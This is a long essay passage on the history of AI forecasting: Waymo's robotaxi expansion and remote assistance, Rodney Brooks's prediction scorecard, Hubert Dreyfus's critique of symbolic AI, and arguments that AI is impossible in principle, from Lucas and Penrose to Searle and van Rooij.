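Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some American cities. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it was operating in 15 cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

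Waymo gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that nearly half of the miles from July to September had no passenger aboard. It isn't clear that the business can pay for itself. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, though it also includes other companies.

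Waymo's cars still need human help. In an unclear situation, a car can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and suggests an answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars were able to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but some requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

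People disagree about how often the cars request remote help. Brooks wrote that people believe it happens every few miles. Hubbard's figures show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, but a car might also request help without stopping. In 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often it happens, and each refused to answer, according to School Bus Fleet.

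Waymo's staffing provides a rough check on how much of the driving its cars do themselves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week. The assistants could have spent only about 30 seconds on each request if the cars had requested help every three miles, or about 35 minutes if they had done so every 200 miles. The true rate is probably somewhere in between. One person for every 43 vehicles cannot be steering them, so the cars are doing nearly all of the driving.

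### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976, published forecasts with dates in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) because he thought people underestimated how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. He promised to grade them every January until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. His main forecasts about driverless taxis are below, with the evidence up to late 2026.

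| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, since Chandler is only a suburb of Phoenix |
| Services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right. Waymo had three cities in January 2025 and five a year later |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right. Waymo had 15 cities in October 2026 |
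| A service in one major US city with pick-up and drop-off anywhere, even within a restricted area | 2032 | Disputed. Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 |

The dispute is about what counts as driverless. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. But he said it wasn't what everyone had expected, because people were helping the cars. He created a new grade for such cases, "hemming and hawing". He also complained that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

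Readers objected in a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), with one arguing that Brooks had made his standard so vague that he could dismiss anything Waymo did, even if people stepped in only once every 1,000 miles. Another reader replied that a car people sometimes operate is not self-driving by any sensible definition. The objectors have the better case, because giving a car occasional advice is not the same as operating it.

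Brooks partly accepted this in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He relaxed the definition for the 50-city prediction to include services with remote help, and declared the prediction correct 18 months early. Relaxing the definition was fair, because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. But he did not apply the relaxed definition to the prediction for 2032. That would have made the prediction too pessimistic by about eight years, unless Waymo's choice of pick-up points means that the prediction still holds.

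His grade on another prediction is harder to defend. In 2018 he forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" (neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In 2022 he wrote that all the candidates seemed to derive from deep learning, and that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else appeared. He now counts language models as fulfilling the prediction, but one of the Hacker News readers pointed out that they are deep neural networks.

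As another reader complained, "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, since one for 2025 is still correct if the event happens in 2060. But when Brooks made these forecasts, executives were promising driverless cars within two or three years, and his forecasts were much closer to the truth. He predicted well how slowly driverless taxis would spread from city to city, but was less accurate about how soon one city would have a useful service.

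### Telling a premature approach from a failed one

Self-driving cars took longer than predicted but proved achievable, at least in mapped cities with some remote help. Much of the delay came from rare situations, like those that made Donald Michie's trip to the tobacconist so hard. Brooks once had to stand in front of a Waymo to stop it squeezing past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out. Engineers can plan a demonstration to avoid such situations, but a taxi service meets them every day, so a car that drove well in 2010 was weak evidence about when anyone could sell rides.

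People can drive and translate, so both tasks are possible for some physical system. Showing that computers could never do them therefore required an argument that covered every program, not just evidence that one method had failed. It is much harder to tell a premature approach from a failed one. Extending the original method worked for neural networks after 2012 but not for hand-written translation rules. In 1969 nobody knew whether it would work for neural networks, because nobody could try it on a large one.

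## How accurate was Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI?

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had taken a wrong path, and he blamed the digital computer as well as the programs people had written for it. He taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) writes that RAND hired Hubert through this connection to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic. Armer delayed the report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, but decided that disliking its conclusion was not a good enough reason to withhold it.

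### Early success and later difficulties

Dreyfus divided AI into game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found the same sequence of early success, confident forecasts and very little further progress. (Pattern recognition had never had an easy success.)

In 1956, a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement since then seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The three years passed without any such theorems.

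A 1963 anthology of AI papers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon, another example of the first-step fallacy. He suspected that all four fields had run into difficulties because programs have to solve certain problems that people avoid.

### What he thought programs lacked

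One human ability Dreyfus described was fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of things outside the focus of attention. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second, which was the only one programs could do, "counting out". Because people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, he thought the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He thought a sense of the whole board had made that part of it look interesting.

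Another ability was separating what is essential in a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic before working out the details. They first sorted its twelve rules into eight that made large changes to a formula and four that made small ones, so that the program could plan with only the eight. Dreyfus pointed out that the sorting took insight, and that the researchers had done it, not the program.

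He also thought that people tolerate ambiguity in a way that programs cannot. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches away when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. People make the phrase only as precise as they need it to be. Dreyfus argued that a computer needs an exact meaning for every word. Since each word's meaning depends on the others, the program would have to settle the meanings of all the words before it could settle any one of them.

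Dreyfus thought the optimism about AI rested on what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of their program GPS with the remarks of a person solving the same problem, and had found five mismatches. They treated these as details to fix, but Dreyfus took them as evidence that the person was doing something other than searching.

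Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving them would take far too long. The alternative was to write programs that reach human results by other means. He argued that these would fail on everyday problems because nobody can list all the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but the race may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program could never finish considering every such fact, but if it ignored some, it would sometimes miss one that mattered.

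### How his claims turned out

Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote tasks and at simple formal ones, such as checkers. He expected only slight success on formal tasks too large to search completely, such as chess, and none on informal ones, such as using ordinary language. The table compares his main claims with what symbolic programs could do by about 1990 and with what any AI system can do in 2026.

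| Claim | Symbolic AI to about 1990 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can do simple formal tasks, such as checkers and elementary logic | Right | Right |
| They can play chess only to a small extent | Wrong. Deep Thought beat David Levy in 1989 | Wrong. No person can compete with the best programs |
| They can play go only to a small extent | Right | Wrong |
| They can make little progress in areas of mathematics that no mechanical procedure can settle | Mostly right | Wrong. Language models have settled famous open problems |
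| They cannot translate ordinary language well | Right | Wrong |
| They cannot recognise varied and distorted patterns, such as faces | Mostly right | Wrong |
| They cannot handle the ill-defined problems of daily life | Right | Mostly wrong for problems people can put into words, less so for physical tasks |
| For now, people should use computers as partners | Good advice | Still often good advice, but AI does many tasks alone |
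| Intelligent machines will have to be non-digital | Unsupported. Non-digital machines did no better | Wrong. Neural networks run on digital chips |

Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules held up well, except on chess. His claims about digital computers in general did badly, because neural networks, which run on digital computers, later did most of the things he had ruled out. For example, he predicted that no digital computer could recognise a face without someone listing the features that matter, and neural networks can. This does not settle whether they have anything like fringe consciousness.

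Dreyfus came close to seeing this possibility when he wrote that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a language was to program it to learn about the world, and quoted Bar-Hillel making the same point. But he rejected learning as a solution because he thought learning a language already required the abilities computers lacked. He considered only one language-learning program successful, and it memorised pairs of nonsense syllables, so he had little evidence of what learning could do.

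Dreyfus's advice on pairing people with machines has held up better. He suggested that a chess player who chose the interesting lines and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. But chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner now adds little.

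The last row matters most because it contains Dreyfus's advice to researchers. For the long run, he recommended thinking about "non-digital automata", and wrote that nobody could yet do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. Researchers who followed this advice would have had no reason to develop neural networks on digital computers.

### Papert's reply

Minsky's co-author Seymour Papert wrote the most detailed early reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated the claims that computers have some limit, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was near. He thought the first claim meant little unless Dreyfus could say where the limit was, since people have limits too. Nobody betting on a horse race knows about every allergy and quarrel that could affect the result, so a program that sometimes misses one is no worse than an ordinary gambler.

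Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do better, even if those machines had failed. Neural networks did work better on much larger machines, although they also needed new training methods and far more data.

Papert also found a serious mistake in Dreyfus's arithmetic. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead, and he used this to explain why computers could manage checkers but not chess. But with about seven legal moves per turn, Papert's figure for checkers, there are about 8 × 10^16 sequences of twenty moves. A computer examining a million of them every second would need roughly 2,500 years. Checkers programs also had to select which moves to explore,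 so the two games differed only in degree.

Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes another objection to Dreyfus's argument, that it commits the "Unthinkable Fallacy" of declaring a procedure impossible merely because one can't think how to carry it out. Dreyfus showed convincingly that nobody could write down all the knowledge a translator needs, and from this he concluded that no digital computer could have it.

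Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He argued that Dreyfus relied on old papers, and that an outsider would mistake the patient technical work of a maturing science for a lack of progress. This was fair about chess, but machine translation and the General Problem Solver had stalled.

Papert's judgement about methods was not much better than Dreyfus's. He said that Dreyfus's followers were extremists, and so were the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Modern neural networks start with random connection strengths, so the romantics were closer to the truth than either Papert or Dreyfus. Papert did correctly expect that a truly intelligent system would have to be very large.

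Part of the dispute was personal. Dreyfus had accused Simon of using a 1962 article on chess combinations to hide the failures of chess programs. Papert answered that the article described rules for human players to follow, and that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the play of existing programs "mediocre". Papert seems to have been right about this, and the accusation probably made it easier for AI researchers to ignore the rest of Dreyfus's report.

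### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves. Its only comment was a phrase from the 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about the wording. The full sentence begins "Still no chess program" and describes the programs of 1965. He had also reported that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in one game in 1960. Later writers turned these remarks into a forecast. *MacHack Attack* says Dreyfus asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, and the anthropology blog CASTAC gives a similar account, but he made no such claim in the report.

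Dreyfus's statement may have been false even in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a chess program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962. Whether the statement was false is hard to settle because "amateur" can mean anyone from a beginner to a strong club player.

The defence doesn't rescue his larger argument about chess. Dreyfus had also written that programmers were "doomed to failure" if they borrowed human methods, such as judging a position, to cope with games too large to search. Greenblatt did something very like this when he gave Mac Hack fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of chess, and it worked. Papert saw that this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Mac Hack was a significant advance, Dreyfus had misjudged where the limit was. If it wasn't, the limit lay beyond most human players' ability, and AI researchers had not been deluded to aim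 for ordinary human skill.

Dreyfus's loss to Mac Hack is weak evidence of how good the program was. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur. Mac Hack's tournament results are better evidence. Greenblatt, quoted by ChessBase, recalled that it beat a player rated 1720, drew with one rated 1880 and had an official rating of about 1523. That made it about as good as a local club player but far below a master, who would be rated at least 2200.

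Many people who knew much more about chess than Dreyfus made the same mistake. Communications of the ACM recounts that in 1970 some grandmasters still maintained that good players rely on intuition, which nobody could program.

### His later books

Dreyfus expanded the report into *What Computers Can't Do*, which had editions in 1972, 1979 and 1992, and also published *Mind over Machine* in 1986 (dates from *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*). In *Mind over Machine*, he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules, while experts respond directly to situations they recognise, so a program made from an expert's rules would not perform as well as the expert. R1's history supports this only in part, because R1 worked out some details more finely than people did.

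By 1992 Dreyfus regarded symbolic AI as a failed research programme, and few researchers would now disagree. He took neural networks more seriously, but suspected that a network would need a humanlike body and humanlike needs to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they can converse about almost anything. But they learned from text written by people, who have both, so their success doesn't show that bodies are irrelevant to how people learned what they wrote about.

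### Later assessments

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and write that he was often right for the right reasons. They praise his account of ambiguity and context but think he became overconfident when he claimed that AI was close to a boundary. Their assessment seems mostly fair, but they also credit him with predicting that decent chess computers were a long way off, even though Mac Hack was playing at club level within two years.

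Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but when he read Dreyfus's report, he found it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He acknowledges that Dreyfus was careless with language, often writing "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with symbolic methods.

Muehlhauser's reading, that Dreyfus objected only to a style of programming, is too generous. In a 1967 paper that Papert quotes, Dreyfus wrote that he was trying to show that digital computers could not behave intelligently, and that a different kind of computer might. He would have had little reason to recommend non-digital automata if he objected only to how computers were programmed. Muehlhauser's reading fits Dreyfus's arguments better than it fits his stated aim. Most of the arguments concern programs that apply explicit rules to listed facts, and they are good arguments about those programs.

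Pamela McCorduck was much more critical. Muehlhauser got the impression from her history of AI that Dreyfus argued poorly, knew little about the state of the field and deserved to be ignored. Papert's examples show that Dreyfus made technical mistakes, but those mistakes did not affect his evidence on translation, much of which came from leading researchers in that field.

A reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, raised a different objection. The reader argued that Dreyfus always said no, like a stopped clock, so forecasters can learn nothing from him even if he was right in 1965. Armstrong answered that Dreyfus had also given correct reasons. Moreover, Dreyfus did not always say no. He expected progress on simple formal problems and little elsewhere. For about twenty-five years, this was a better guide to where symbolic programs would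 succeed than a blanket "no", with chess the main exception.

### Could readers in 1965 have known?

Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good reason to find Dreyfus's report somewhat implausible, because he had no background in computing, he contradicted the experts, and philosophers had contributed little to AI. But they conclude that computer scientists should at least have accepted that he might be right, and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the report persuasive at the time, but admits that he might never have opened it, or might have assumed that the experts had seen some technical flaw in it.

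Readers could check several of Dreyfus's claims separately instead of judging him as a whole. They could look up the failed forecasts he quoted and read what insiders had written: Bar-Hillel on translation, Newell on the unsolved problems of the General Problem Solver, and Claude Shannon on the differences between computers and brains. Anyone who did this would have had good reason to expect symbolic AI to disappoint for years, even without trusting Dreyfus, who was an outsider to the field.

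Dreyfus's claim that no digital computer could do better had much weaker support. It rested on philosophical arguments and a short record of small machines. A reader who tried the checkers calculation would also have found him unreliable about what computers could search. In 1965, a reader could therefore accept his account of the existing programs and still doubt that he had found the limits of digital computers.

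## What became of the arguments that AI is impossible in principle?

Dreyfus drew much of his evidence from programs that had stalled. Other critics have argued that AI must fail whatever programmers try. Four such arguments come from mathematical logic, translation, the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation. They differ greatly in what they rule out, and two of them rule out almost nothing that we could observe a machine doing.

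### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with definite rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a formula G for any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic. G is equivalent to the statement "this formula has no proof in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So a consistent system cannot prove G, which means G is true.

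Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true match the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system has a formula G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
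4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. This holds for any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

One response is to give the machine the formula G as an extra axiom. Lucas replied that the enlarged machine has a new formula of the same kind, and so does a machine that keeps adding such formulas by rule. Turing had objected that beating one machine does not mean beating all machines, and that people make mistakes too. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, so even a trivial difference would be enough.

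The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the machine's system is consistent. This may be easy for a small textbook system, but a machine that matched a human mathematician would probably have an enormous program, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it was consistent. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege to point out a contradiction in the logical system that Frege had spent years developing.

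The argument also requires that human reasoning be consistent and that people know it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every formula, so step 2 would not apply to it. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes that they withdraw when they notice them, and that "we can, in a sense, decide to be consistent". But someone who resolves to correct their contradictions may still hold many they haven't noticed.

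*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) calls the assumption that people make no such errors the Infallibility Hypothesis, and lists Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those concerned about it. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Armstrong and colleagues find a related assumption in Lucas's argument, that a real computer program behaves more like an ideal formal system than like a person. A language model, for example, can print a false statement about arithmetic even when the chips running it do every multiplication correctly. Its output need not form a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it in the way Lucas's argument requires.

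In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The second book includes a version that does not require anyone to inspect the machine. Suppose I am a machine whose reasoning matches the system F. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. Adding the assumption that I am F gives a larger system, which must also be sound, so its Gödel formula is true. But I have just established that formula by reasoning within the larger system, which cannot prove it. Penrose concluded that I am not F. The philosopher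 David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the belief that one knows oneself to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. If so, Penrose should have given up that belief instead of the assumption that he is a machine.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. Lucas still accepted that people would one day build machines to reproduce any given piece of mental behaviour, and that machines would outdo people at some of them. The only failure he predicted was over a machine's own Gödel formula, which nobody has written out for a language model. He also wrote that if a sufficiently complex machine did answer the question about its formula correctly, it would "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act",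 so by his definition no success could count against him.

Armstrong and colleagues extracted the weaker prediction that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. This has little support so far, and none of the approaches that stalled failed to progress because of self-reference. Penrose made a riskier prediction, that the brain uses a physical process no computer can simulate, perhaps involving quantum effects in tiny tubes inside nerve cells. Nobody has found such a process, and language models have proved important theorems, so even if it exists, a machine can do a great deal of original mathematics without it.

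### Bar-Hillel's box and pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument about translation was much easier to test. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story in which little John looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen and not a writing instrument because they know roughly how big these objects are. Bar-Hillel argued that no program had this knowledge and that nobody could supply it. Since such sentences occur at least occasionally, he concluded that a program without a human editor could not match a qualified translator.

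He also explained why looking at more of the text would not help. Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that the meaning of a word becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers. A program might learn to translate "pen" as *plume*, the French word for the writing instrument, whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

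Partial success could also be misleading. Bar-Hillel estimated that the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence might allow tens of thousands of English renderings. If a program settled all but four words and left three choices for each of those, only 81 renderings (3^4) would remain. The job would look nearly finished, but he expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody could supply the knowledge. When colleagues suggested supplying it, Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He recognised that people infer such facts instead of storing them, and that a machine might conceivably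 do the same. But he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time.

This was a good reason to expect no quick success. But it did not justify his claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning, because the lack of a proposal in 1960 did not show that one was impossible. His own example also weakens the objection about the encyclopedia, since if people can choose the right meaning without storing infinitely many facts, a machine might be able to as well.

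Language models use the whole passage to interpret each word, roughly as Weaver suggested. The connection strengths they learned in training provide much of the background knowledge that Bar-Hillel's intelligent reader would bring. A model predicting the next word in billions of sentences makes fewer errors if it learns what people put in playpens and in pockets. Bar-Hillel's longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), includes a critique of the "overestimation of statistics", but machines eventually got this knowledge through statistical learning.

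His famous sentence is now a poor test, because many texts quote it and explain the answer. A better test is a set of 273 questions modelled on Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the permit. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported that a language model answered about 90 per cent of them correctly, and models have improved a great deal since.

Bar-Hillel was right that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, since it took more than fifty years. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that the quality of automatic translation, even of scientific material, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". This was wrong, because judges in the field's annual competitions have rated the best programs level with professional translators for some language pairs. His advice to have a person correct the machine's output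 was sound for decades, and people still follow it for important documents.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not argue that machines would perform badly. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't say so.

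Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him, purely from the shapes, which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are answers as good as those of a native speaker. Searle's argument is roughly this:

1. A program specifies only how to manipulate symbols according to their shapes.
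2. The man in the room carries out the program and understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough to produce understanding.
4. Brains do produce understanding, so they must do it through physical causes that a program alone does not provide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's argument as an attempt to show that digital computers can never understand language or think. But Searle considered brains to be machines, and thought that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could also think.

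The best reply is that step 3 does not follow from step 2. The man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say he would be running a second system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle found this absurd but had no independent way to show it was false.

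People's intuitions about the room may also be unreliable, because the story makes the task sound small. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion connection strengths and needs about two calculations for each to produce a word or part of a word. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 11,000 years to do this. The amount of calculation doesn't show that the process involves understanding, but picturing someone shuffling paper is a poor way to judge what it involves. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that the argument has little force for people who don't share Searle's intuitions.

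Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not leave anyone wet. But a computer that simulates someone doing addition does add. People who disagree about the Chinese room disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and Searle assumed an answer by comparing it to rain.

No performance by a machine could refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Language models that converse fluently in Chinese are close to what he imagined. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked for predictions in the intuitions around the argument and extracted three, slightly reworded here:

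- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers in symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding and will not succeed by their approach.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does.

They concluded in 2014 that the first two had proved correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI, and that it was too early to judge the third. Their verdict on the first seems too generous, because a claim that something "may help" is hard to prove wrong, and researchers left symbolic AI because other methods worked better, not because philosophers had explained understanding.

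The second prediction was right, but it provides little support for Searle's main argument. He wrote that his reasoning applied to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, so it covers both SHRDLU and neural networks running on digital chips. It therefore cannot explain why SHRDLU's approach failed and neural networks succeeded.

How the third prediction has fared depends on what counts as brain-like. It looks good if neural networks count, because they borrow some ideas from the brain. But Armstrong and colleagues contrasted ordinary programming on a computer with building an AI out of brain-like components, and Searle insisted that even a program simulating every nerve cell would not understand. By his standard, today's language models belong on the programming side, which is far ahead. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since developers have spent vastly more on digital computers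 than on devices made of living or artificial nerve cells. Still, Searle's intuition gave no reason to expect the programs to do so well.

### Is it intractable to learn a human-like mind?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody can produce human-like thinking by training a machine on data, because this would take an astronomical amount of time and other resources.

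They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to new situations as a person might. The standard is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has only to do slightly better. In symbols, it must satisfy:

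Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's response to situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like responses to it, *B* is the set of all possible responses, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

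Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. If the time doubled with each extra bit, going from 50 bits to 100 would multiply it by about 10^15. Like most such proofs, theirs assumes that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

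The proof uses a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, and must work out which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. The first case would hold if the best program beat guessing, and the second if it didn't. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such learning method exists.

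Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems are at best "decoys".

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) contains the main published objection to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as learning from examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows the examples to come from any source that a fast program could imitate, including cryptographic functions designed to have no learnable pattern. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

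Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would show that no program could feasibly learn to sort the photographs, though AlexNet did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

This also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made it easier by providing perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on any source. Real learning methods have built-in tendencies that suit some kinds of data, as AlexNet's suited photographs. Showing that human-like AI is out of reach would require proving that no such tendencies could suit human behaviour.

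Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof, which is that people can carry out complicated procedures, including encryption, so their behaviour must include hard cases. He answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Nobody could learn to predict the result if the data left out a secret key, but this would reveal little about intelligence. He claims only that nobody has proved that a machine cannot learn to be human-like, not that he has proved it can.

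Guerzhoy seems to be right. Language models predict acceptable next words far better than chance, even after thousands of words of text. This is good evidence that human writing is not one of the unlearnable sources, although no finite test can refute a theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit. The formal task also rewards behaving like people rather than matching their ability, so even a sound version of the argument would not rule out a machine that could prove theorems nobody else could prove.

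Van Rooij and colleagues made some testable predictions. They expected rigorous tests to show AI systems behaving differently from people, and language models still make mistakes that few people would. But they wrote that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which would let them dismiss almost any contrary result. Their prediction that performance could not scale up to situations of human complexity has done badly, since within about two years language models were settling famous open problems in mathematics.

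### A sound result and an unproved premise

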